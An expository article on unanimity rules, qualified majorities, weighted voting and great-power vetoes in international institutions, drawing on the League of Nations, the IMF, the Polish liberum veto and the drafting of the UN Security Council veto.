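# Unanimity rules and great-power vetoes in international institutions

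## What is a veto, and which other voting rules do international bodies use?

On 24 October 1931, thirteen of the fourteen states on the Council of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, voted for a resolution calling on Japan to pull back its troops in Manchuria by the middle of November. Japan voted against it. The Council could act only if all its members agreed, so the resolution failed.

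A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision by voting against it. Japan had one because the Council worked under a unanimity rule, which gives every member a veto. On the UN Security Council, only five of the fifteen members have a veto: the permanent members China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the European Union, every government can veto decisions on tax and security, but on most other subjects a large enough majority can outvote any of them. Governments must choose a voting rule whenever they set up a body together, whether it is to carry letters, lend money, inspect weapons or oversee artificial intelligence, and more often than not they have chosen something other than unanimity.

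### The same vote under different rules

Under a simple majority rule, a proposal passes with more than half the votes. A qualified majority rule requires a larger share, such as two-thirds. In the Council of the EU, where a minister from each government votes, a qualified majority is normally 55% of the member states representing 65% of the population. Under weighted voting, some members have more votes than others, typically because they contribute more money or, in a body that regulates a commodity such as coffee, because they buy or sell more of it. Under consensus, a proposal passes without a vote if no member formally objects.

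Suppose that a body has ten members, all of them in the room. Eight favour a proposal, one opposes it and one abstains.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | Fails | One member voted against |
| Consensus | Depends on what the opponent does | A formal objection prevents consensus; silence lets the proposal through |
| Simple majority | Passes | Eight of nine votes cast, or eight of ten members |
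| Qualified majority of two-thirds | Passes | 89% of votes cast, or 80% of members |
| Qualified majority of 85% | Depends on how the body treats the abstention | 89% of votes cast is enough; 80% of members is too few |
| Weighted voting with an 85% threshold | Depends on how many votes the eight hold | Fails if the opponent alone holds more than 15% of all votes |
| Veto for some members only | Depends on who the opponent is | Fails if the opponent holds a veto; otherwise eight votes will usually do |

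Consensus is the hardest of these rules to define. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, found that its meaning varies from one body to the next. The World Trade Organization (WTO) defines it strictly as the absence of a formal objection from any member present, so a government that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by abstaining or staying silent. In the UN General Assembly, where members adopt roughly three-quarters of resolutions without a vote, an abstention has sometimes been enough to trigger a roll call. For example, members once voted on a routine resolution about the International Atomic Energy Agency, with 146 in favor, none against and five abstaining.

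What happens after an objection matters more. In the General Assembly, an objector can force a vote but will probably lose it. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, called consensus a kind of informal unanimity because a single dissenter can force a vote, though the formal voting rule then decides the outcome. Delegates know how that vote would go and bargain accordingly. In 1974, delegates to the UN conference on the law of the sea even agreed not to vote on substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Before voting on the text itself, they needed a two-thirds vote to establish that those efforts were exhausted.

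When a body that decides by consensus has no fallback vote, any member's objection has the effect of a veto. NATO has no fallback vote. In March 2011, days after French, British and American aircraft began bombing Libyan government forces, Turkey blocked the alliance's planning for the campaign by withholding its agreement. WTO members may decide most matters by simple majority, with one vote each, but they hardly ever do, so an objector there has something close to a veto, even though the treaty does not provide one.

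### Blocking, disobeying and leaving

A veto lets one member block a proposal alone, while a blocking minority is a group of members large enough to keep a proposal below its voting threshold. In a ten-member body with a two-thirds rule, four members can block a proposal together, since the remaining six make up only 60%, but none of the four can block it alone. Supporters of the proposal therefore need to win over only one of the four, whichever is easiest to persuade, whereas a member with a veto does not depend on partners who might change sides. EU law normally requires a blocking minority in the Council to include at least four governments, so that two or three of the largest cannot block a proposal by themselves.

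Blocking a decision is also different from disobeying it, which a state can do without a veto. In February 1933 the League's Assembly, in which all members sat, took up the Manchurian case under an article of the Covenant (the League's founding treaty) that excluded the votes of the parties to a dispute from the count. Japan again cast the only vote against. This time, as the U.S. Department of State's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* records, its vote did not count, and the Assembly adopted a resolution that found against it. A month later Japan gave notice that it would leave the League, and it kept Manchuria.

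Losing the veto did Japan little practical harm, but the other members now had an agreed finding and a committee to hold them to their policy of not recognising the regime Japan had installed.

Sovereign states can very often ignore a vote they have lost. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* builds a mathematical model on the assumption that nobody can force a country to follow a collective decision, and finds that unanimity is the best rule over a wide range of conditions. The assumption holds less well where a body can carry out its own decisions, and a veto is worth most there. For example, a government that loses a vote on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan cannot undo the loan by ignoring the vote, because the Fund has the money and pays it out.

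Members may also be able to leave, as League members could after giving two years' notice. Treaties that set up majority or weighted voting are more likely to contain an exit clause than those that require unanimity, which is consistent with exit serving as insurance for members who may be outvoted. Exit protects a member less than a veto does, because the others can carry on without it. The difference is smaller when the body depends on that member's money, because it will then listen to that member whatever the voting rule. The political scientist McIntyre, whom Zamora quotes, called this influence "invisible weighting" in 1954.

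### The default outcome

How much a member gains by blocking a decision depends on the default outcome, or what happens if the members adopt no decision. Usually things stay as they are. For example, a postal union that cannot agree on a new rate keeps charging the old one.

The League's Covenant had a much more dangerous default. Under Article 15, when a serious dispute came before the Council and mediation failed, the Council wrote a report with recommendations. If every Council member except the parties to the dispute agreed to the report, no League member could go to war with a party that complied with the recommendations. If even one refused, this protection did not apply, and League members kept the right to "take such action as they shall consider necessary", which included war from three months after the report.

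So a government that wanted to be free to go to war needed only one friendly member on the League Council. The drafters had prevented the parties to a dispute from blocking the Council's report themselves, but any other member could still block it, and doing so left the parties free to fight the war that the League existed to prevent. If the default had been a continued ban on war, blocking the report would not have had this effect.

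### From unanimity to a mixture of rules

Nineteenth-century diplomats mostly took unanimity for granted. States were sovereign and legally equal, and letting others outvote a state seemed incompatible with both principles. *Unanimous Consent in International Organization* describes how many people came to treat the unanimity rule as an inevitable consequence of sovereignty, because they believed that nothing may limit a state against its will. Robert Cecil, the British delegate who helped draft the Covenant, held that "all international decisions must by the nature of things be unanimous".

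By then this was already untrue. The technical unions, which governments had founded to run shared services such as mail, had been taking majority votes for decades. The Universal Postal Union's *Convention and final protocol*, signed in Paris in 1878, sorted proposals made between congresses by what they touched:

- Changes to the articles on postage rates, transit charges, registered mail and the division of revenue needed unanimity.
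- Changes to most of the other articles needed two-thirds of the votes.
- Questions of interpretation needed a simple majority, except for disputes between members, which went to arbitration.

Governments kept their vetoes over money but gave them up over administration. They could accept being outvoted on administration because the unions did narrow work, much of it run by experts, who minded losing a vote less than diplomats did. A member that was very unhappy could also leave on a year's notice.

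The votes were also less equal than they looked. Each country had one, but the convention counted all the French colonies together as one country, and did the same for the Danish, Spanish, Dutch and Portuguese colonies. It also counted British India and Canada as countries, so each of these empires had at least one vote more than an ordinary member. Openly weighted voting is older. Zamora traces it to the commission that governed navigation on the Rhine, founded in 1804, whose members cast weighted votes to choose its chief inspector. The later International Institute of Agriculture let each state choose how much to contribute, which determined its number of votes.

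Article 5 of the League of Nations Covenant, written in 1919, required the agreement of all members represented at a meeting for decisions of the Council and the Assembly, "except where otherwise expressly provided". Procedural matters, including the appointment of committees of inquiry, needed only a majority, and two-thirds of the Assembly could admit a new member. Article 15 excluded the votes of the parties to a dispute, so Japan could not block the decision against it in 1933. It had been able to block one in 1931 because the Council was then acting under Article 11, which contained no such exclusion. Over the years, the League also made increasing use of procedures that allowed a majority to prevail.

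After 1945 no single rule dominated. Most UN agencies adopted majority voting, often with a two-thirds requirement for important matters. The Security Council required a qualified majority and gave five members a veto. The IMF and the World Bank weighted their members' votes. NATO, the Council of Europe and the Arab League kept unanimity, wholly or in part. The law professor Eric Posner called the result a "bewildering variety" in *Voting rules in international organizations*.

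In a dataset of 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, about 45% began with majority voting, 35% with unanimity and 20% with weighted voting, according to Forethought's informal research note *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to choose unanimity. The dataset gives each organisation a single label, although many use several rules at once.

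### Weighted votes at the IMF

In the IMF, for example, each member has a small number of basic votes, plus further votes in proportion to its quota, the sum it commits to the Fund. Basic votes make up about 5% of the total across all members. Quotas reflect a formula based on the size and openness of a country's economy, the variability of its receipts and capital flows, and its reserves.

Most day-to-day decisions, such as approving a lending programme, need 50% of the votes, while major policy decisions need 85%. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, puts the American share at 16.49%. If the United States votes no, the other members have at most 83.51%, so a major policy proposal fails. This veto is a blocking minority of one member, not a power the rules grant to the United States by name. It applies only to decisions that need 85%, so the other members can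 outvote the United States on an ordinary loan.

Amendments to the Fund's founding treaty need acceptance by three-fifths of the members, and those members must hold 85% of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. As the IMF has 191 members, the 77 smallest could also block an amendment if they acted together, however few votes they held. Boston University (2025) describes both the United States and Europe as having an effective veto over changes to the quota formula, which also need 85% of the votes. Europe's veto, however, is a blocking minority that lasts only as long as enough European governments vote together.

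Raising the voting threshold can reduce the largest member's share of power. Voting theorists measure a member's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose without its vote. Suppose three members have 50, 30 and 20 votes. If a proposal needs more than half the votes, three coalitions can win: the largest member with either of the others, and all three together. The largest member is indispensable to all three coalitions and each of the others to only one, so the largest has three-fifths of the power. If the threshold rises to 85%, only the coalition of all three can win. Each member is then indispensable, so the largest member's share of the power falls to one-third.

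Something similar happens at the Fund. Leech's 2002 study, which *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reviews, found that American power is much greater than the American share of the votes but declines steeply as the threshold rises. Leech also found that the 85% requirement severely limits the Fund's ability to make decisions. The high threshold therefore gives the United States a secure power to block decisions but makes it harder for it to get the decisions it wants.

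The United States cannot lose its IMF veto through a change in quotas unless it agrees, because such a change needs 85% of the votes. Its veto would be at risk if voting shares followed the world economy. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* cites reports that applying the 2010 formula again would raise China's voting power by more than seven percentage points and lower that of the United States by about two and a half. That would leave the United States with roughly 14%, too little to block any decision alone.

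## What does a unanimity rule protect, and what does it cost?

The United States can veto any change to the IMF's quotas that it dislikes. Other governments would like the same protection, but each additional veto makes it harder for an institution to do its work. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock modeled this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They were writing about citizens and the state, but the model fits any group that must make decisions together.

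### Choosing the cheapest rule

In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a person has to choose a voting rule before knowing which proposals will come up. They expect a loss whenever the group decides against their wishes. Buchanan and Tullock call these losses external costs, and they are highest when any single member can act in the group's name. For example, if any resident could order repairs to their own street and send the bill to all taxpayers, the town would repair far too many streets. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under a unanimity rule because anyone can block a decision that would harm them.

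Reaching agreement also takes time and effort. This cost grows with the number of people who must agree, and fastest near unanimity. The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. The following table uses invented figures for a ten-member body.

| Votes required | Expected cost of being outvoted | Expected cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if being outvoted costs ten times as much |
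|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 5 | 35 | 305 |
| 7 | 20 | 8 | 28 | 208 |
| 8 | 12 | 13 | 25 | 133 |
| 9 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 75 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The member should want a threshold of eight votes for an ordinary decision, but unanimity if being outvoted would do ten times as much damage. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a sensible group uses several rules, requiring near-unanimity to take away property or rights that people already have, and fewer votes for ordinary public services. They found nothing special about a simple majority. The Universal Postal Union's 1878 convention had likewise set different thresholds for different decisions.

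The model also explains why a government might refuse to join a body. Suppose this member would lose 29 by going without a common policy. For ordinary decisions, it would join only if the threshold were seven or eight votes. With six, it would fear being outvoted, and with nine or ten, it would expect to lose more through bargaining than the policy was worth.

The model's weak point when applied to states is its assumption that members do not know which side of future votes they will be on. An oil exporter can guess how it will vote on oil. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that their reasoning has little relevance where lasting coalitions are easy to predict and one of them already has the upper hand when the group chooses its rules. The governments that wrote the UN Charter already knew which of them were great powers.

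### Exploitation and deadlock between states

Posner and Alan Sykes applied the same trade-off to international organisations, under the names "exploitation costs" and "decision costs". They point out that majority voting lets through proposals that do more harm than good. Suppose a proposal gives six members $1 million each and costs the other four $5 million each. The members would lose $14 million overall, but the proposal would still pass by six votes to four unless the organisation required unanimity.

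A unanimity rule would also block many good proposals. If a project gives nine members $10 million each and costs the tenth $20 million, the group gains $70 million, but the tenth member will vote against it. The others could pay that member $20 million and still keep the $70 million gain, but governments find such payments hard to arrange.

According to Forethought, Posner and Sykes expected states with similar interests to accept lower voting thresholds, because they have less to fear from one another. They expected the same of states that give more weight to the future, which tend to be richer. They therefore predicted lower thresholds in bodies made up only of rich states than in bodies with poor or mixed memberships. The OECD fits this prediction poorly. Its members are mostly rich and mostly agree with one another, which lets it move quickly on policy, yet it decides by unanimity.

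World trade fits the theory better. *A framework for WTO reform* (Pauwelyn, 2026) describes how the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), began with flexible rules, majority voting and no binding dispute settlement. As the obligations became more binding and harder to escape, members began deciding by consensus, because being able to block a decision mattered more to them once they could no longer ignore it.

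Posner and Sykes thought every existing voting system was unsatisfactory because none both protects members and lets the group decide efficiently. They proposed quadratic voting, in which members buy votes on each proposal and the price is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The four members that stand to lose $5 million in the first example would buy more votes than the six that stand to gain $1 million, and the proposal would fail. A member could still block something that mattered greatly to it, but it could not afford to block everything. Posner and Sykes conceded that the idea may be too new or unusual for governments to adopt soon.

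### How often would everyone agree?

Unanimity becomes much harder to reach as the number of members grows. If each member has a 95% chance of favouring a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* members favour it is 0.95ⁿ. That is about 77% for five members, about 25% for the EU's 27, and about one in 20,000 for the UN's 193. For 27 members to have the same chance of agreeing as five, each would need about a 99% chance of favouring the proposal.

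Most of the difficulty in passing a proposal under unanimity comes from winning the last few votes. The table shows how the chance that a proposal passes in a 27-member body changes if the rule allows a few members to be outvoted.

| Members whose opposition the rule can override | Votes required out of 27 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 25% |
| One | 26 | 61% |
| Two | 25 | 85% |
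| Three | 24 | 96% |

A body that gives up unanimity can therefore require far more than a simple majority. In this example, letting the others override three members removes almost all of the deadlock, and a proposal still needs the support of 24 governments.

Real bodies differ from this calculation mainly because governments' interests are correlated. If all 27 governments always wanted the same thing, a proposal would pass 95% of the time under any rule. If they thought alike on half of all proposals and independently on the other half, about 60% of proposals would pass under a unanimity rule.

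Governments also redraft proposals. If each draft had an independent 25% chance of passing, five drafts would have a 76% chance of producing one that passed, but the same government usually objects each time, so the drafters have to weaken the text until that government can accept it. The proposal that passes may do much less than most members wanted. The other members can also offer the objector money or support on another question. A body with a unanimity rule may therefore adopt nearly everything that comes to a vote and still achieve little, because nobody puts forward a proposal that one member is certain to block.

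Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022), whose results Forethought summarises, surveyed about 1,000 delegates to around 50 international organisations. Delegates to bodies that decide by consensus rated them as worse at solving problems. These ratings are opinions rather than measured results, and bodies that take on harder problems may be more likely to choose consensus.

### Hold-outs

A member may vote against a proposal because the proposal would leave it worse off. It may also withhold its consent from a proposal it likes until it obtains a concession, often on an unrelated matter. A member that does this is called a hold-out. Hungary has bargained this way in the EU.

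In the earlier example, a project gives nine members $10 million each and costs the tenth $20 million. The tenth member needs $20 million to break even. But the other nine gain $90 million between them, so the tenth could ask for $80 million and they would still be better off paying than giving up the project. The others do not know exactly what the project costs the tenth member, so it has a reason to exaggerate its loss.

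One of the nine winners can also demand compensation by pretending to be a loser. If this member and the real loser each demand $50 million, the remaining eight would have to pay $100 million for a project that brings them $80 million. The project fails, even though many ways of sharing the gains would have left all ten better off.

If the rule requires nine votes instead of ten, the eight willing members need only one of the two hold-outs and can choose whichever demands less. Each hold-out knows this and reduces its demands. In the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock use this difference to explain why decision-making costs rise so steeply near unanimity. Under a unanimity rule, every member has a monopoly on its own consent, which the group needs, and the most stubborn members get the best terms. Their example is a rule in some American towns that lets the owners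 of 20% of nearby properties block a change in land use. Getting consent from 80% of the neighbours is much easier than getting it from all of them.

A hold-out that is content with the default outcome can wait as long as it likes, so it can extract more concessions than one that urgently needs the decision. A deadline further weakens the position of a government that needs the decision. Governments that expect to need each other's votes later also have a reason to limit their demands.

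Apart from a veto, small states have few ways of getting a powerful state to listen. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* describes blocking rights as a credible way for even weak states to stop a decision and ask the powerful for concessions. When the larger members complain of blackmail, the smaller state may feel that they are negotiating with it properly for once. A unanimity rule lets a state block a decision whether it is defending a vital interest or holding out for more concessions.

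### Does a veto protect a state from domination?

Buchanan and Tullock count the losses that a member expects. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to want protection even when no loss is likely. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not that power is used, and he called this domination. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still has to watch the master's moods and stay in favour. Pettit later applied the idea to relations between states.

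On this view, a small state has a complaint against simple majority voting even if the majority always treats it well. If the other members of a union could rewrite the state's tax laws by majority vote, its government would have to keep them friendly, and might drop domestic policies that it thought would annoy them. With a veto over tax, it would not need to worry about this.

The argument holds for decisions that the body might impose on the state. It is much weaker for decisions that the state needs, because the rule that protects it from a hostile majority also gives every other member power over it. Suppose one member of a ten-member alliance faces an invasion and asks the others for help. Under a simple majority rule, it needs the votes of five of the other nine. Under a unanimity rule, it needs all nine, and any of them can refuse or demand something in return, even if the state's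 survival is at stake.

A veto protects members that are satisfied with the default outcome and leaves members that need it to change exposed to the vetoes of others. The same state can be in both positions, since it may want to be left alone on tax but badly need help on defence. Rae (1975) concluded that, in political decisions generally, vulnerability to the authority of others seems inescapable and no system can give everyone a right of consent. Someone who objects to the status quo has not consented to it either, and under a unanimity rule a single opponent of change can keep that person bound by it.

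A veto also cannot stop harm that comes from outside the institution. In October 1931 China sat on the League Council alongside Japan and could have vetoed any resolution it disliked, but it could not use that veto to stop the Japanese army. Similarly, a government's veto over a common trade policy does not protect it against a neighbour that cuts off its gas.

In Pettit's account, power is acceptable when the people under it can effectively contest how it is used, so freedom from domination does not require a veto. For a state in an international body, this could mean a treaty that limits what the majority may decide and a court that can strike down decisions that exceed those limits. This protects the state without letting it block decisions the others want. It suits an organisation whose members obey its court, but where members ignore the court, a veto is the safer protection because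 it stops the decision from being made.

### Rules that members will obey

A majority rule is useful only if the losers go along with the result. The economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli model this problem in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. Members vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if everyone takes part. For example, if a customs union raises its common tariff and one member keeps the old one, foreign goods can still come in through that member. Nobody can force a member to comply, and the only penalty for defying a vote is that cooperation ends. A member that has lost a vote therefore compares what it would save now by defying the result with what it would lose later.

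In an example with ten members, a joint action brings each member a benefit of 10. Taking part places a burden of 4 on each supporter and 18 on each opponent, so a supporter gains 6 and an opponent loses 8. With six supporters, the action is just worth taking, because supporters gain 36 in total and opponents lose 32. With five, it is not worth taking, because the total gain is 30 and the total loss is 40. If someone could enforce the result, the best rule would therefore be to require six votes out of ten.

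Without enforcement, an outvoted member can save 8 by refusing to take part. Suppose each member has a 70% chance of supporting any given action, independently of the others. Under the six-vote rule, cooperation is then worth about 2 per member in each future round. Members will obey only if this stream of 2s outweighs an immediate 8, which requires them to value a benefit in the next round at roughly 80% or more of the same benefit today (a discount factor of at least 0.8).

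Raising the threshold to eight votes makes compliance harder. A member that loses the vote still saves 8 by defecting, while cooperation is worth less because the group acts less often, so the discount factor now has to be about 0.84. Only unanimity removes the problem, because then no member has to act against its interests. Maggi and Morelli prove that, in their model, the best rule that members will obey is always either unanimity or the rule they would choose with perfect enforcement.

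In the example, however, all ten members agree only 3% of the time, and cooperation under unanimity is worth about a twelfth of what it would be under the six-vote rule. Unanimity is the best choice only when members would not obey a rule that makes cooperation more valuable.

Several predictions follow from the model:

- Majority rule is easier to sustain when governments are stable and the body takes decisions often, because members then have more future cooperation to lose.
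- When some decisions matter much more than others, the best arrangement may be unanimity for the sensitive ones and majority rule for the technical ones. This is close to the advice of Buchanan and Tullock, but for a different reason: a member that loses a sensitive vote is more tempted to defect.
- Majority rule is easier to sustain when members have similar interests. One might expect such members to choose unanimity, since they would often reach it. But similar interests also make the organisation more valuable, so members have more to lose by wrecking it.
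- Payments to the losers help to sustain majority rule, though not if governments care very little about the future.

Maggi and Morelli also suggest, without fully working it out, that if some members are much more powerful than others, the best rule may give vetoes only to the powerful ones. A state that could manage well without the organisation has less reason to obey a vote it has lost.

The model also predicts that organisations which change their rule will move from unanimity to majority and never back. The EU has extended majority voting into areas that once needed unanimity, and the International Organization for Standardization made a similar switch in the 1970s. But *What Consensus?* (Gould 2016) coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making, and the GATT also moved towards consensus. Some of these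 cases may be compatible with the model, because no member has a true veto if the others can fall back on a majority vote. But the prediction looks wrong for the WTO, whose members hardly ever vote.

Compliance also matters less when willing members can act without the rest. Maggi and Morelli extend their model to such cases and find that, where members would not obey a majority, those that voted yes should act without the others if there are enough of them. This limits what a single opponent can block, but the opponent can still block decisions that need its participation, such as inspections of its own weapons.

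### The liberum veto

The most famous unanimity rule was that of the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, which was one of the largest states in Europe. Nobles elected about 170 deputies to its lower house. These deputies had long tried to pass laws by general agreement, which in practice often meant wearing down or ignoring a few objectors. In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński objected to extending the session beyond its six-week limit, and the presiding officer treated his objection as binding. Because the Sejm regarded a session's laws as a single package, all the session's work was lost. Any deputy's right to stop the proceedings became known as the liberum veto, Latin for "free veto".

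Defenders of the Polish-Lithuanian unanimity rule saw it as a guarantee that neither the king nor a majority could take away the nobles' liberties. Dalibor Roháč's *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic* (2008) argues that unanimity made sense in a country so divided by religion. The protection was unreliable, though. When the Sejm of 1658 moved to banish the Polish Brethren, a small Protestant sect, the other deputies ignored the objection of a deputy who belonged to it. A veto tended to succeed when a powerful noble family backed the deputy who cast it.

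Foreign governments soon saw how useful the rule was. An outsider who wants to block a majority has to win over a large part of a parliament, but under a unanimity rule it needs to bribe only one member, and it can choose the cheapest. If each of 170 deputies had only a 1% chance of being willing to take a bribe, the chance of finding at least one would be about 82%. Russia, Prussia, France and Austria all paid Polish politicians at various times. At the Sejm of 1744, which was debating a larger army, a deputy revealed that he had received Prussian money to break up the session. The Sejm ended without enlarging the army. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

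The neighbours also worked to keep the rule in place. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty to prevent changes to the Commonwealth's constitution, and in 1768 Russia made itself the guarantor of a settlement that kept the veto for important matters of state. Russia, Prussia and Austria took large parts of the country in 1772.

Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the veto. In the nineteenth century, the Kraków school held that the Poles had ruined their state through their own disorder, most famously the veto. The rival Warsaw school put more weight on the neighbours' aggression and on the reforms the Poles were making when the state fell. Others treat the veto as a symptom, because the wars of the mid-seventeenth century had devastated the country and great families with private armies were stronger than the king. These families could also wreck a Sejm without using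 the veto, by wasting its time.

The veto probably did not cause the decline by itself, since the Sejm had managed for decades with a loose form of unanimity while the country was strong. But it made the decline much harder to reverse, because raising taxes and enlarging the army both needed the Sejm's approval. Nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league for an emergency, under which the Sejm decided by majority. Reformers used a confederation to adopt a new constitution in May 1791, which abolished the liberum veto. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 the three neighbours had divided up what was left of the country.

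## How does the Security Council veto work, and why was it granted?

The founders of the United Nations gave only five states a veto on the Security Council. Earlier vetoes were more widely held: any deputy could block decisions in the Polish Sejm, as could nearly any member of the League of Nations Council in that body.

The veto comes from Article 27 of the UN Charter. Each of the Council's fifteen members has one vote, and a procedural decision needs nine votes from any members. Every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" (United Nations, *Chapter V*), so a permanent member can defeat a draft by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. China and Russia vetoed a draft on the expert panel for Iran sanctions in 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*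 (2026).

The permanent members cannot adopt anything by themselves. They have five votes and need four more from the ten elected members, so any seven elected members can block a draft together. Until the mid-1960s, the Council had six elected members, and a draft needed seven of the eleven votes.

| Type of decision | Examples | Can a permanent member veto it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Putting an item on the agenda, adjourning, inviting a non-member to speak | No |
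| Peaceful settlement | Investigating a dispute, recommending terms to the parties | Yes, unless it is a party to the dispute, in which case it must abstain |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, military action | Yes, even if the action is against itself |
| Membership and appointments | Admitting a state, recommending a Secretary-General | Yes |

### Abstentions and empty chairs

Since its first year, the Security Council has not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although Article 27, read literally, requires all five permanent members to vote yes. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a review of the Council's early practice, counts 64 apparently non-procedural decisions between 1946 and 1954 that passed while at least one permanent member abstained. One of them recommended Israel for membership in March 1949. Some elected members objected that the Council could not change the Charter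 through its own practice, but none formally challenged the result. All five permanent members accepted the practice, and the International Court of Justice upheld it in 1971.

A permanent member can therefore abstain to let a decision pass without supporting it. In January 2020, resolution 2504, on aid deliveries into Syria, passed with four of the five abstaining. According to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, that had happened only three times before. In principle, all five could abstain and nine elected members could adopt a resolution on their own.

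Staying away does not count as a veto either. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council from January 1950 because Chiang Kai-shek's government still held China's seat after losing mainland China to the Communists. North Korea invaded South Korea in June, and the Council recommended that UN members help the South. The Soviet government called the resolutions illegal, arguing that two permanent members, the Soviet Union and the rightful government of China, had been absent. The other members replied that absence counted as abstention. The Soviet representative returned on 1 August and was vetoing draft resolutions on Korea by September.

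### Voting in one's own case

A party to a dispute must abstain from voting in the Security Council, under a rule similar to the one that stopped Japan's vote from counting in the League Assembly in 1933. This duty applies only to decisions on peaceful settlement, so a permanent member that invades a neighbour can veto sanctions against itself.

The duty to abstain also depends on someone establishing that there is a "dispute" and who the parties are, and the Council has preferred not to decide these questions. In February 1946 Syria and Lebanon complained about British and French troops on their territory. Britain and France denied that this was a dispute but abstained anyway, and the Council voted without settling the point. In 1951 the Council considered Egypt's restrictions on shipping in the Suez Canal. Egypt argued that Britain, France, the United States, Turkey and the Netherlands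 were all parties, since each had made the same complaint against it. All five voted in favour of the resolution. If they had abstained, only six members could have voted, one too few to adopt it.

### The double veto

Permanent members can veto matters of substance but not of procedure, and Article 27 does not specify who decides which is which. In June 1945 the great powers declared that the "preliminary question" of whether a matter is procedural itself requires their agreement. This allowed a permanent member to veto twice, first by voting against treating a proposal as procedural, which made it a matter of substance, and then by voting against the proposal.

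The Soviet Union used a double veto in May 1948, after Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia. Chile proposed a sub-committee to hear evidence about the takeover. Eight of the eleven members voted to treat the proposal as procedural, but the Soviet Union was one of the two against, and the Council's French president ruled that its vote made the proposal subject to veto. Four elected members challenged him because they did not accept that the great powers' declaration bound anyone else. Six members voted to overturn his ruling, one short of the seven they needed. The proposal then received nine votes but failed because the Soviet Union voted against it.

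China tried the same thing in September 1950 and failed. The Council had voted to invite the People's Republic to a debate about Taiwan, and Chiang's representative insisted that this was a matter of substance. Nine members voted to treat it as procedural, and only he voted against. The British president declared the question settled. When Chiang's representative protested, the president treated this as a challenge to his ruling and put the ruling to a vote. No member voted for or against it or abstained, so it stood.

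Under the Council's rules, a president's ruling stands unless the members overturn it, so a double veto worked only if the president recognised it. In 1959 the president overrode an attempted Soviet double veto concerning a sub-committee on Laos, and the practice fell out of use.

### Choosing the Secretary-General

The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, but only on the Security Council's recommendation. That recommendation is not a procedural matter, so each permanent member can veto a candidate. In March 1953 Denmark proposed Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister. He had enough votes to win, but the Soviet Union voted against him, and the Council settled on Dag Hammarskjöld of Sweden. Judges of the International Court of Justice also need the Council's support, but a majority is enough to elect them, and no state has a veto.

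The great powers intended this difference. When the American delegation explained its voting plan to Stalin and Churchill in February 1945, it listed the Secretary-General's election among the decisions that would need every permanent member's vote.

### Dumbarton Oaks and Yalta

American, British and Soviet diplomats began drafting the Charter in August 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. They agreed that the great powers should have a veto but disagreed about whether they should be able to use it in their own disputes. Stettinius (1944), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt*, reported that the British wanted to bar parties to a dispute from voting on it and that the Americans had taken a similar position. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over everything except procedure, including whether the Council could consider a dispute.

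Roosevelt received the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, in his bedroom to argue the point. According to Stettinius, in *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)*, Roosevelt told Gromyko that American husbands and wives in trouble could state their case but never voted on it. He also warned that the Soviet plan would face difficulty in the US Senate. Stalin (1944), in *Roosevelt Papers*, replied that the leading powers had to be unanimous on all questions, including those that directly concerned one of them, and mentioned "certain absurd prejudices" against the Soviet Union.

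Unlike the members in Buchanan and Tullock's model, who are uncertain which side of future votes they will be on, Stalin had reason to expect that the Soviet Union would often be in the minority. The League had expelled it in December 1939 for attacking Finland, and he was still complaining about this when the three leaders met at Yalta, in Crimea, in February 1945.

Roosevelt had by then proposed a compromise: a great power would abstain from decisions on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes but keep its veto over enforcement. Churchill applied the plan to Hong Kong, then a British colony. According to the American interpreter's minutes, Bohlen (1945), in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, he reasoned that if China demanded the territory back, neither China nor Britain could vote on how to settle the matter peacefully. But Britain could veto any action against itself, so nobody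 could force it to give up Hong Kong. Stalin objected that China would want a decision, not just a chance to express its opinion. But the Soviet delegation accepted the plan the next day, and it became Article 27 with almost no change in wording.

### The fight at San Francisco

Fifty states met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to finish the Charter. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the opposition to the Yalta formula. He accepted a veto over military force, because the great powers would do most of the fighting, but he told reporters, "What we object to is a veto on a talking match", as Dee recounts in *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*.

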